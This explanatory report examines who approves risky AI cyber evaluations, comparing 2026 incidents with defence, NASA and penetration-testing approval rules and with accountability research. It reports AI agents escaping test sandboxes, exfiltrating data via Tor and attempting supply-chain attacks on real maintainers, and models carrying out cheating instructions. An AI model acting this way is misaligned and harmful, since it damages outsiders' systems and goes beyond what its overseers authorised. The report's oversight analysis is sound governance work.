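In AISI's test, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs between 25 and 28 July. Internet access was a "deliberate part" of the testing, according to AISI's technical report as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons. So someone had chosen to accept the risk of giving agents that access, at least for earlier models.

But AISI says only that the trade-off "was judged to be acceptable", without identifying who judged it, when, or for which models. It also describes the open connection as standard in its cyber testing. Most likely, someone granted a standing permission when models were weaker and nobody has reviewed it since. AISI already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations, so it kept open access for the tests in which agents were actively trying to hack. That kind of exception seems important enough to require a senior official's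 approval.

The results also show why approving a whole class of tests can be risky. Anthropic's Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, or about 3%. The other five models had no such incidents in 44 runs. These rates are rough because some agents reused accounts and materials that an earlier agent had left online, so the runs were not independent. Still, the same network setting seems to have carried far more risk with one model than with the others, and a general approval for "cyber ranges" wouldn't reflect that difference.

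The developers also approved part of the setup by letting AISI disable the classifiers. OpenAI says the simulated network was the intended "authorization boundary" and agents had no permission to interact with anything beyond it, but AISI had not built this boundary into the network rules. In August, OpenAI promised to review how it assesses outside testers' requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and how it agrees on stop conditions. This implies that someone at OpenAI can refuse such requests, but the company doesn't identify who.

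AISI stopped its test much faster than OpenAI stopped its own on 19 July. On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team running the evaluation started to investigate within minutes, and AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. In its account, AISI doesn't mention having to find someone senior enough to give permission. Detection was the weakness, since the activity had begun three days before the alert and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran.

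### Testing the same behaviour in a simulation

In the most serious part of the July incident, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, and a human maintainer rejected it. This was an attempted supply-chain attack, which compromises software that other people will install. On 28 September, UK AISI reported on a new evaluation that tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for the same behaviour. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that the maintainers in this evaluation were simulated. AISI found that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

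AISI therefore learned how often these models attempt such an attack without exposing any real maintainer to one. The July test had a different purpose, so AISI couldn't simply have replaced it with the September test. But the September test shows that an organisation can study very dangerous behaviour without a live connection, so providing one is a choice about how much risk to accept.

Anthropic built a simulation based on its Mythos 5 incident and found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Each time the newer models did so, they had first correctly stated that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about whether they would do the same on the real internet. A live test would give better evidence, but it would put people at risk who never agreed to take part. It seems reasonable to simulate first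 and to require anyone who wants a live connection to explain what they couldn't learn from the simulation.

### Who decided in each case

Almost everything known about these cases comes from the organisations involved, so the cases can't show how often evaluations reach real systems. Anthropic missed one of its own incidents at first, and Google said nothing publicly until a newspaper asked. The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* reports that in early August Irregular declined to say whether the flaw had affected any other clients. Irregular had already told Google by then. Later that month, it wrote that it had waited for "all relevant customers" to comment publicly, but Google did not do so until about a month later.

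The cases also can't be used to rank the developers by safety. Anthropic has reported the most incidents in Irregular's environments, but it has also described by far the largest search. The four developers' cases share one contractor and probably one underlying fault, so they are closer to one piece of evidence about outsourcing than to four. OpenAI's in-house test did more damage than any of those cases. None of these organisations has described a test that an approver refused or made safer, so nobody can compare approval systems by their results.

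In the table, "undisclosed" means the organisation has not published an approver's name or role, though someone may still have approved the test. METR's investigation at Anthropic could fill some of these gaps, because the agreement allows employees to share confidential information and runs for at least eight weeks, compared with the six days METR's reviewers spent at OpenAI.

| Case | Who designed the test | Who configured it | Who approved the risk | Who noticed | Who stopped it |
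|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, four incidents from January 2026 | Irregular built the scenarios; Anthropic wrote the claim that there was no internet access | Irregular's environment had the open connection; Anthropic removed the classifiers | Undisclosed | Anthropic, by searching old transcripts in July and August | Nobody during the runs; Anthropic halted all cyber evaluations on 23 July, on whose order is undisclosed |
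| OpenAI, tests at Irregular | Irregular | Irregular set the network; who approved the lowered safeguards is undisclosed | Undisclosed | Irregular, which told OpenAI on 29 July | Irregular paused the evaluations afterwards |
| Meta, disclosed in August | Irregular | Irregular, according to Meta | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Google, May 2026 | Irregular | Irregular | Undisclosed | Irregular, which told Google in late July | No person; Google says the model stopped itself |
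| AISI, 25–28 July | AISI | AISI opened the network and disabled the classifiers with the developers' permission | AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models; the person is undisclosed | AISI's security team | AISI, within an hour of the alert; who gave the order is undisclosed |
| AISI, simulated test of GPT-6 Astra | AISI | AISI, with simulated targets | Undisclosed | AISI's researchers, who were measuring this behaviour | Not applicable, since no real system was a target |

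## How defence, spaceflight and security testing authorise dangerous tests

AI developers have disclosed almost nothing about who accepted the risk of their 2026 tests. In older fields that run dangerous tests, outsiders can often learn this from the rules, which assign the decision to a particular post before the test begins. The US military requires a higher-ranking approver for a greater risk. Federal agencies require one official to sign for each computer system, and NASA gives its engineers a separate reporting line to its top leadership. Security firms that break into networks and buildings work under written permission from the client.

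### How the US military matches the approver to the risk

The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, sets out a method for managing the hazards of weapons and other equipment, including during tests. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists a September 2023 amendment as the current version.

In the 2012 text, engineers rate each hazard by how severe an accident could be and how probable it is. A Catastrophic accident could kill someone or cost at least $10 million, and a Critical one could put three people in hospital or cost at least $1 million. Marginal and Negligible cover smaller harms. Probability ratings run from Frequent down to Improbable, which generally means a chance of less than one in a million. A last level, Eliminated, is for hazards that no longer exist. A matrix combines the two ratings into a High,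 Serious, Medium or Low risk.

The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), an instruction on engineering, fixes who may accept each level. A programme manager can accept Low and Medium risks. Serious risks go to a programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, and High risks go to the acquisition executive for a whole service, such as the Air Force. (Under the Air Force's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026), the middle post has had a new title since July.)

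Suppose a drone under test could lose its radio link, leave the test range and crash on a public road. The ratings below are invented, but the levels and approvers follow the rules.

| State of the test | Severity | Probability | Risk level | Who must accept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design, flying near the road | Catastrophic | Occasional | High | Service's acquisition executive |
| Engineers add a separate device that cuts the engine at the range boundary | Catastrophic | Remote | Serious | Programme executive officer |
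| Trials confirm that the device works, and the team moves the flights far from any road | Catastrophic | Improbable | Medium | Programme manager |

The severity stays the same because a crash could still kill someone. A Catastrophic hazard can't drop to Low unless the team eliminates it, and training or warnings don't count as elimination. The manager has a good reason to make the test safer, since a safer test needs a less senior signature, but also has a reason to argue for a lower probability.

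The official must accept the risk before anyone is exposed to it. Gill (2012), in the consultant's briefing *MIL-STD-882E*, explains that an acceptance holds only for a given configuration and environment, and that the programme needs a new one if the risk rises. AI developers could adopt this rule unchanged. Under it, AISI's old judgement about internet access would have lapsed when much stronger models arrived, and OpenAI would have needed a new signature to restart its evaluations on 7 July.

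For Serious and High risks, the command responsible for the exposed people and equipment must also agree, through a representative of equal rank to the approver. This requirement protects soldiers better than it protects outsiders, because the driver on the public road has no such representative and a company like Hugging Face wouldn't have one either.

The people who accept these risks have other goals. According to Air Force News Service's *Air Force delivers on acquisition transformation, redesignates executives as PAEs*, the retitled executives are supposed to deliver weapons faster as well as ensure accountability. The Air Force Test Center (2022) therefore adds a useful step to its own tests. The test team writes a safety plan and proposes a risk level, an independent board checks both, and a separate "test execution authority" accepts or rejects the remaining risk. The center's 2022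 revision discourages that authority from attending the board's meeting, perhaps so that reviewers speak freely. It also lets teams make minor changes without new approval, so an AI developer that copied the procedure would have to specify that opening a network connection is never minor.

The military scale also covers much smaller harms than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, since even a $50,000 loss has a grade and an approver. A developer could use these grades almost unchanged, but would need to add data theft, which the military counts only by its financial cost.

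### Rating software by its autonomy

Probability is the hardest part to transfer to AI evaluations. Engineers can estimate how often a valve fails from records of similar valves, but nobody has comparable records for a new AI model, and AISI's July test showed how much models can differ under the same network settings.

The Department of Defense has a similar difficulty with ordinary software, conceding that the failure probability of a single function is "difficult at best" to determine and can't be based on historical data. Its engineers therefore consider how severe an accident could be and how much control the software has. Software is Autonomous if it controls dangerous equipment and nobody could reliably step in before an accident. It is Semi-Autonomous if an independent safety mechanism would have time to act. Severity and control together determine how thoroughly the team must analyse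 and test the software.

If the team skips that work on the most critical software, it must record the software's contribution to the risk as High. The programme manager then has to pay for the missing work or prepare the case for someone more senior to accept a High risk. This approach suits AI evaluations better than the probability matrix does, because a developer knows an agent's tools, network access and working time in advance, even when it doesn't know how often the agent will misbehave. OpenAI's agents in July would have counted as Autonomous, since they ran without a monitor.

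The required analysis transfers less well to AI. For the most critical software, engineers must examine the requirements, architecture, design and code. They can do this for a flight-control program, but an AI model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers that nobody can read the way engineers read code. Developers could rarely complete the analysis, so nearly every dangerous-capability test would go to executives as a High risk. That seems right for a hacking agent with an internet connection, but it would waste executives' time for a test on a computer with no outside connection. A developer would need a lower risk grade for tests whose isolation someone has independently checked.

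The military also ranks protections. The best is a design that removes the hazard, followed by design changes that reduce it, engineered safety devices, warning devices, and finally signs, procedures and training. Teams should avoid relying on that last group alone for Catastrophic or Critical hazards. In this ranking, giving an agent no network connection is a design choice, a monitor is a warning device, and a prompt telling the agent to stay off the internet is a sign.

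Arnold Engineering Development Complex's *The Department of the Air Force Mishap Prevention Program* (2026), the rules of an Air Force test site in Tennessee, puts the probability of human error in safety-critical work at between one in a thousand and one in ten. A team that relies on a person to act therefore can't rate the probability of an accident below level C, which the military standard calls "Occasional". An AI developer could apply the same limit when it relies on on-call staff, since a prompt response to the alert did not stop the run quickly in OpenAI's September breach. Arnold's rules also forbid teams to leave a hazard out of the analysis just because nobody can quantify it.

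It is hard to establish whether all this prevents accidents. The Defense Department requires the method across its weapons programmes, so there is no obvious group of similar programmes without it to compare them with, and better equipment and training also affect the accident rate. The system's own specialists value formal risk acceptance. A conference presentation from NDIA (2023), a defence-industry association, lists it among the features that any replacement standard must have. They also consider the current standard incomplete, and a later NDIA presentation reports 62 gaps in it. Both presentations offer professional opinions rather than evidence about accidents.

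### A decision that the official can't delegate

Reserving a decision for a senior post achieves little if the holder can freely delegate it. The *412th Test Wing Test Safety Handbook* (Demsher, 2025), a guide for the Air Force's test wing at Edwards in California, lists among its references a 2024 memorandum delegating authority to approve high-risk tests. Federal rules on information security are stricter about delegation. NIST's Special Publication 800-37 (second revision, December 2018) describes an "authorising official", a senior official who decides whether a computer system may operate. A representative can do nearly all the preparation, but the official must personally make and sign the decision, because signing it means accepting the risk.

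The official receives the system's security plan, an assessment of whether the protections work, and a list of unrepaired weaknesses with dates for fixing them. The official can approve the system, approve it with conditions, or refuse. Approval either has an end date or depends on continuous monitoring, and a significant change can reopen the decision. The official must consider risks to individuals, other organisations and the country as well as to the agency, so the decision would have to account for a test's danger to an outside company.

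OpenAI's framework, by contrast, lets the chief executive delegate the acceptance. A chief executive could not personally sign for every evaluation. Under NIST's approach, an agency can appoint several authorising officials, each for particular systems. An AI company could similarly appoint two or three executives for reduced-safeguard tests and publish their job titles.

The Defense Department's version of this framework includes a permission for tests, called an interim authorisation to test. Under the department's 2014 instruction, an official could grant one only if the test needed a live operational environment or live data, for example because the team could not practically reproduce the conditions elsewhere. The authorisation normally lasted less than 90 days and expired when testing finished. The system could not do any real work under it, and the team first had to check every protection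 that it could check outside the live environment. The department reissued the instruction in 2022 and announced a replacement for the framework in September 2025, so these details may have changed.

This permission suits the decision that went wrong at AISI, because approval for a live internet connection would end unless someone renewed it. But ninety days is too long for AI research, since a model's behaviour can change over a single training run. An AI developer should tie the expiry to a specific model version as well as to a date.

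The official would have weaker evidence for an AI test. A federal assessor compares a system with a long catalogue of known protections, most of them meant to keep intruders out or limit what ordinary users can do. No equally mature catalogue exists for containing a capable AI agent. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox before July, and the agents still got out. An official who signed for such a test would be accepting considerable uncertainty about whether the protections worked, and the record should make this clear.

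A requirement to sign also achieves little if nobody enforces it. In November 2014, the inspector general of the Office of Personnel Management, the US government's human resources agency, reported that 11 of the 21 systems due for authorisation that year were running without valid authorisation. The inspector general recommended that the agency consider shutting such systems down, but the agency kept them running. In 2015 it disclosed that intruders had stolen background-check records on about 21.5 million people. Valid signatures might not have stopped the theft, so the case is little evidence of whether authorisation works. But it suggests that a test system should be built so that it can't start without a current approval, instead of relying on staff to notice that one is missing.

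### Challenger, Columbia and the engineers' route to the top

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that the freezing night would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints. They wanted to wait until it was at least 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature at which the seals had flown. On that earlier flight, hot gas had leaked past some of them.

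On a conference call, NASA managers challenged the evidence, and Thiokol's managers asked for a private break. During the break, a senior executive told the vice-president of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol's managers then reversed the recommendation over their engineers' objections. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people aboard died.

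The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the NASA officials who made the final decision had not known of Thiokol's original written recommendation or of the engineers' continuing opposition. The commission concluded that these officials would very probably not have launched if they had known all the facts. The managers on the call had in effect accepted the risk on behalf of the people above them. OpenAI's leaders were in a similar position in early July 2026, when they did not know about the message board that on-call staff had found.

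Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of a shuttle. Working engineers tended to say about 1 in 100, while managers said 1 in 100,000. The shuttle eventually flew 135 times with two losses, or about 1 in 68. A disagreement that large can easily change where a hazard falls in the military's matrix, so whoever supplies the estimate may in practice choose who signs. Estimates for AI agents are likely to vary at least as much. A developer could reduce this problem by recording both the team's preferred estimate and the highest credible one, and using the higher figure to pick the approver.

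NASA changed its safety organisation after Challenger, but a similar failure followed. In January 2003, a piece of foam insulation struck Columbia's left wing during launch. Engineers asked several times for images of the wing from military cameras, mostly outside official channels. Managers did not pursue the requests. One engineer drafted an email warning of possible grave danger but didn't send it because he did not want to bypass his superiors. Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

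The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers had in effect asked engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have required proof that it was safe. The engineers could not prove this without the images they had requested. OpenAI's 30-minute rule reverses this burden of proof for on-call staff, at least as written.

The board recommended an independent technical authority to control safety requirements and any exceptions to them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA's project-management rules, NPR 7120.5, now give specialists in engineering, safety and health their own chain of command and funding that the programmes don't control. Before a manager takes a risk with people's safety, these specialists must agree that it is acceptable, the people who would bear it must consent, and the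 manager must formally accept it.

The rules also let an employee who thinks a decision is seriously wrong formally dissent and require a review at the next level of management. Both sides set out the facts and their reasons in writing, and the dispute can go as far as the NASA administrator. In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both declined to recommend launching the shuttle Discovery because they were worried about foam. The administrator, Michael Griffin, heard their reasons, overruled them and took responsibility. The flight went well, though that does not prove he was right. Unlike with Challenger, the warning reached the person who made the decision, and everyone knew whose decision it was.

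AI companies could easily adopt formal dissent. The on-call staff of 27 June might not have used it, since they saw no reason to stop the run, but it would have given the team that noticed the message board in May a recognised way to ask for a ruling. A separate chain of command is harder to set up, and it protects specialists only if the managers whose tests they review don't control their budgets and promotions. It would also need to work much faster than NASA's. A shuttle launch came after months of reviews, but an evaluation team can start thousands of agents in an afternoon, so the specialists would have to approve types of test and examine only the exceptions.

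Astronauts consent to the risks of spaceflight, since they know about them and can refuse to fly. A company on the internet that an AI test might harm does not know the test is under way, so it cannot consent beforehand. Developers therefore have a reason to tolerate much less risk of harm to outsiders than of damage to their own systems.

NASA's safety record since the reforms is too short to show whether they work. The shuttle flew 22 more times after Columbia without losing a crew. It had lost two crews in its first 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was about two in three even without the reforms. NASA also redesigned the foam and began inspecting the shuttle in orbit, so even a longer record would not isolate the effect of technical authority.

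### Penetration tests and the Coalfire arrests

Penetration testers are the closest human equivalent to the agents in a cyber evaluation. A client hires them to attack its systems and report how they got in. Without permission this would be a crime, so the two sides first sign rules of engagement, a document that lists the permitted targets, methods and hours, the people to call in an emergency, and the conditions for stopping. According to NIST's guide to security testing, Special Publication 800-115, these rules let the testers carry out the agreed activities without asking for further permission. An AI developer gives an agent the same kind of advance permission when it gives it two hours and a set of tools.

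The European Union has extended this practice to live banking systems. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, important financial firms must undergo a threat-led penetration test at least every three years. Testers imitate real criminal or state-backed attackers without the knowledge of the bank's defenders. A small control team inside the bank manages the test's risks and can suspend it. The bank's senior management approves the scope and the financial supervisor validates it. Outside testers must carry insurance that covers negligence and misconduct.

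A control team would have helped in several of the 2026 incidents. It knows what the attackers are supposed to do and what the defenders are seeing, so it can tell an expected attack from one that has departed from the plan. As far as anyone has disclosed, OpenAI's responders had no one in that role on 27 June, when they had to judge a strange event during a hacking test. When a developer hires a contractor such as Irregular, a control team with members from both companies could confirm before the test whether the network is open. The insurance requirement could also apply to AI evaluations, because it would give victims a better chance of compensation and insurers a reason to inspect the containment.

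Rules of engagement are less reliable with an AI agent than with a human tester. A human who finds an unfamiliar server can stop and call the client, and knows that going out of scope could end their career or lead to prosecution. An agent may carry on, as some of Anthropic's models did. Developers therefore need to build the permitted scope into the network, so that the agent can't reach anything else, and treat the written instructions as a supplement.

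Bank tests also provide little public evidence on accidents. Banks and supervisors keep the results largely confidential because publishing them would reveal weaknesses in live systems. Outsiders therefore can't count how many tests caused a disruption or how many a control team stopped in time.

Even human testers with a signed contract can get into trouble if the client lacks the authority to give permission. In 2019, Iowa's state court administration hired the security company Coalfire to test its buildings and networks. Just after midnight on 11 September, two Coalfire employees, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, entered the Dallas County courthouse and set off an alarm. They waited for the police and showed them a letter of authorisation that listed state officials to call.

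The deputies were inclined to believe them, but the county sheriff arrived and had them arrested. He argued that the courthouse belonged to the county, so the state had no power to let anyone break into it. State officials then said they had not expected a night-time break-in, and the contract documents were inconsistent about the permitted hours. The two men spent the night in jail on burglary charges. Prosecutors reduced the charges to trespass, then dropped them in January 2020. In January 2026 the county agreed to pay the men $600,000 to settle a lawsuit.

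The testers had done roughly what their contract described, but they spent a night in jail because officials had not settled who could authorise the test. An evaluation engineer might similarly be blamed for a test whose limits nobody senior had agreed. The case also shows the limit of any internal sign-off. A chief executive who approves an AI evaluation can accept risks to the company and answer for the result, but cannot give an agent permission to enter a system that belongs to someone else.

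## Experiments on accountability and delegation

The approval rules in defence and spaceflight are based on the idea that people judge a risk more carefully when they have to sign for it. Psychologists have tested this idea for decades and found that accountability can make people think harder, but it can also make them say what their boss wants to hear or defend a mistake.

### When having to explain a decision improves it

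*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed research on when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. It concluded that people think most self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, want an accurate answer and have a legitimate reason to ask. Few workplaces meet all these conditions. In an interview published by Government Executive (2017), Philip Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement.

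*Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability*, a 1989 paper by Tetlock and two colleagues, reports an experiment in which participants responded to accountability in three ways. Those who knew their audience's views shifted towards them. Those who did not know these views, and had not yet taken a position, considered the issue from more sides. Those who had already taken a position spent most of their mental effort justifying it.

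All three responses could occur when a company approves an AI evaluation. An engineer who knows that the head of research wants results by Friday has a reason to write a proposal that the head of research will like. If nobody asks about the network settings until the agents are running, the engineer has a reason to defend those settings. To encourage self-criticism, a company would have to ask for reasons before the team settles on a configuration, and choose a reviewer whose preferences the team can't predict, perhaps at random from a qualified pool.

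Most of this research used laboratory tasks, but *Do the Right Thing* tested professional staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise either the most accurate information or whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to. A security engineer and a researcher with different managers might therefore stress different facts about the same AI test, which is a reason to hear from both.

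A US National Academies chapter on intelligence analysts adds that accountability can change what analysts say they think without changing how they think. A reviewer reading a well-written justification can't easily tell whether the engineer considered the risk before choosing the settings or only when filling in the form.

### Answering for the decision or for its result

Under process accountability, people answer for how they reached a decision, including the evidence they sought and the alternatives they considered, whereas under outcome accountability they answer for the result. A manager who approved a reckless test that happened to hurt nobody would be judged badly under process accountability and well under outcome accountability.

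*Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared ways to stop people from putting more money into a failing course of action. Judging participants on their decision process instead of the outcome was one of the three methods that worked best. Making a bad result less threatening also helped.

This is weak support for process accountability because later researchers could not reproduce the result. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one attempt, a failed one by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues in 2021. They followed the original procedure as closely as possible and found no effect, then tried again with a stronger form of accountability. Rollwage, Häusser and Schulz-Hardt (2023), in *Does holding decision-makers accountable make them less loss averse*, also found no effect of either kind of accountability in two experiments on loss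 aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains.

A forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, provides better evidence because it lasted ten months, which gave people time to learn. Starting in August 2014, 1,850 participants answered up to 137 questions about the probability of events such as a North Korean missile test. The researchers randomly assigned participants to be scored on their accuracy, their forecasting process, or both. The process score combined measures of effort with other forecasters' ratings of their written reasons.

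The researchers measured accuracy by the Brier score, which adds up squared errors, so lower is better. Someone who always answers 50% to a yes-or-no question scores 0.5. When they averaged each group's forecasts, the outcome group scored 0.28, the combined group 0.30 and the process group 0.33. The outcome group had a fairly small lead over the process group, about a quarter of a standard deviation, which grew over the season. For individual forecasters, the gap was only about 0.02.

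The process group's explanations were more persuasive, with readers changing their own forecasts after 10.6% of them, compared with 8.2% of the outcome group's. Those changes improved readers' accuracy by about the same amount in both cases.

These results count against judging people on process alone, but someone who approves dangerous AI tests has much less opportunity to learn from outcomes than the forecasters, who received clear answers to more than a hundred questions. Anthropic did not find its January incident until August, so for about seven months whoever approved that test would have had a good record on outcomes. A company can examine the reasons for an approval on the day it is given. The tournament's combined system also seems promising, because individuals under it were about as accurate as those judged on outcomes alone, and their explanations were nearly as persuasive as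 the process group's. An AI developer could similarly require written reasons for each approval, then compare them with what happened in the test, including any near misses.

### Whether the approver should also decide on a restart

Barry Staw, who co-wrote the 1992 experiment, reported in 1976 that people commit more to a failing course of action when they are personally responsible for it. If this effect is strong, the person who approved a test should not also decide whether to restart it after a warning, a choice someone at OpenAI had to make on 7 July.

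However, *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021) found no such effect among 365 participants, who invested more in the more promising projects. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* lists that failed replication and another with mixed results. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for the effect. Real banks tended to reduce their commitment to failing courses of action after their top managers changed, which is consistent with Staw's finding. But new managers may differ from their predecessors in other ways, and a bank in trouble may be more likely to replace its managers.

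Someone might also persist with a failing course to protect their reputation. *Staying the course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) reports three experiments, with 3,888 participants, in which people trusted decision-makers more if they persisted. An engineer who stops a colleague's test may therefore seem less reliable, even if stopping is correct. This is a reason to agree on stopping conditions before a test, when nobody has to abandon anything yet.

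### Delegating to a machine

A manager can also avoid an uncomfortable decision by setting a goal and leaving someone else to choose the means. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar kind of delegation with 597 Americans. Each participant saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for every point reported, so lying could raise the bonus to at most 60 cents. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while others instructed a simple computer program to do it.

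| Method | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Reported each roll personally | 95% |
| Explicit rules | Specified which number the program should report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Examples | Chose one of three sets of reports to train the program, from honest to always reporting six | About 50% |
| Broad goal | Set a seven-position dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

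In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and the results were very similar. The likely explanation is that turning a dial lets participants profit from a lie without spelling it out, which they have to do when they write a rule.

The 15% figure probably overstates the effect. Köbis and colleagues counted participants as honest only if they set the dial fully to accuracy, and someone choosing among its seven positions at random would do that about 14% of the time. The main findings held when they analysed the reported numbers instead of these categories, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its exact size.

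Suppose a manager gives an evaluation team until Friday to find out the most a model can do. The team may give the model open internet access to get a better result, and the manager benefits without having asked for it. An approval form could make this harder by requiring the manager to write "the agents will have open internet access and no classifiers" instead of "cyber evaluation approved". The manager would then have to either knowingly accept that risk or change the settings.

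The experiment supports this idea only indirectly. The participants knew they were cheating, whereas a manager may fail to think about the network. They also used the dial only with a computer program. In a later experiment, 390 participants wrote instructions in their own words for both people and AI models. They reported asking for cheating in about 25% of cases, with no clear difference between instructions for people and those for AI models. A manager who gives written instructions to a human team may therefore behave more like the participants who wrote explicit rules.

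Across the die-roll experiment and a similar one on tax evasion, human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even when refusing cost them money, while AI models carried out roughly 60% to 95%. An engineer can therefore be a safeguard against bad instructions, which these models often were not. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are far behind current ones, so the percentages don't describe the agents that companies now test. The most effective countermeasure was to end the user's instructions with an explicit ban on the particular act. This fits Anthropic's new rule that testers should phrase limits as instructions.

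People can also get a result they would rather not ask for by choosing who carries out the task. When Köbis and colleagues let participants select agents by their records, they preferred dishonest ones. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an earlier experiment in which people tended to choose human agents who would give the least to others. An AI developer could similarly get a careless test by hiring the contractor that asks the fewest questions, though there is no public evidence that any developer hired Irregular for this reason.

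Delegation can also improve behaviour. The same paper reports that groups cooperated more when they delegated to artificial agents in a game where everyone risked a loss if the group contributed too little. Those players would have suffered from their own selfishness, whereas much of the possible harm from a dangerous AI evaluation falls on outsiders, so the cheating experiments are probably the closer comparison.

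### How people divide blame between a person and a machine

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people about imaginary crashes that killed a pedestrian. The car had a main driver and a second driver who was supposed to correct the main driver's errors. Either could be a person or a machine. In the first experiment, 786 Americans rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility on 100-point scales.

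When only one driver made a mistake, participants rated that driver about 64 points higher, whether it was a person or a machine. But when the main driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in, they rated the person about 17 points higher than the machine. The machine's rating was 68 when both drivers were machines, but 53 to 57 when it shared control with a person, even though it behaved the same way.

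This effect was again about 17 points in a second experiment, but it was 11 points when 375 participants read realistic newspaper articles and less than 3 points in a nationally representative sample of 2,000. People seem to blame the human more, but the most representative result suggests that the difference is small.

Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) found in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* that participants mainly blamed the driver, even though they recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash. An on-call engineer can be in a similar position. OpenAI's on-call staff of 27 June, for example, may have had no say in the decision to run the evaluation without monitors. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled.

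Neither experiment tested how people would divide blame between an engineer and an executive. Participants could blame the driver, the car and its manufacturer, but not anyone who had approved the car for use on the road. Awad and colleagues did ask some participants about the car's programmer, the closest equivalent to an evaluation engineer, but dropped those answers from the analysis. The experiments also measure whom people blame, which is different from who deserves it. A company wanting to guard against this bias could investigate who approved a test and under what conditions before examining what the on-call staff did.

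### Testing an approval rule directly

The participants in these experiments were in a very different position from the staff of an AI company. Awad and colleagues paid most of theirs between 30 and 60 cents. The forecasters were more like AI company staff, since 94% had completed four years of higher education and they worked on difficult questions for months, but a bad forecast could not damage anyone's computer. The tax experiment by Köbis and colleagues came closest to real harm, because cheating reduced a donation to the Red Cross. An executive with a product to release has much more to lose, which could make them more careful or more inclined to defend an earlier decision.

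None of these experiments tested approval rules for AI evaluations, but a developer could do so fairly cheaply. It could write a set of test proposals, some with known faults hidden in them, such as an open network connection, and randomly assign reviewers to different rules. Some reviewers might only have to sign, while others would have to describe the worst plausible harm to an outsider. The developer could then count how many faults each group caught and how many safe proposals it rejected. Nobody outside the company would be at risk, because the developer would not need to run the tests.

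## The arguments over who should hold each decision

Until a developer runs such a trial, the choice of an approval rule has to rest largely on argument. Four groups could make the decisions about a dangerous test: the company's leaders, the engineers who understand the settings, an independent department inside the company, and outsiders who speak for the people the test might harm. Almost nobody wants one group to decide everything. People mainly disagree about who may accept a risk to people outside the company and who may overrule that person.

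### Formal authorisation by leaders

In July 2026, Anna Corsaro, a security analyst who has worked on Italian government programmes, argued for formal authorisation in HSToday's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Cyber Incident Raises a Governance Question Most Coverage Missed*. She argues that switching off a safeguard "must be treated as a formal act" because it changes what an agent can reach. Before the test, someone should write down which systems the agent may and may not reach, and which behaviour ends the run. Someone who did not design the test should watch it, and the company should attack its own sandbox before relying on it. These steps have to be arranged in advance because nobody can review an agent's actions as they happen. The security company Sysdig counted more than 17,000 actions in a single weekend in the attack on Hugging Face.

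Corsaro asks who authorises such a test but doesn't say it must be an executive. The argument for an executive is that executives set the company's risk tolerance, so they can tell whether a test falls within it. They also set deadlines and budgets, so they can choose a slower test with better containment, which engineers usually can't do.

In *Designing Responsibility*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017) argues that people are responsible for a result if they helped cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. A signature also makes it hard for an executive to plead ignorance, because the form they signed reads "open internet access, no classifiers". Even an executive who signed nothing may have no excuse, because Thompson does not accept ignorance from people who should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. Since the summer of 2026, every executive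 at a major AI developer should have known that agents sometimes escape their test environments.

One objection is that approval delays tests that safety depends on. Corsaro calls the burden of her process minimal compared with that of an incident, which may be true of the paperwork but leaves out the waiting. Developers use the results of these tests to design their safeguards. If an executive takes three weeks to sign, staff who keep using the model in the meantime do so before anyone has measured its dangers.

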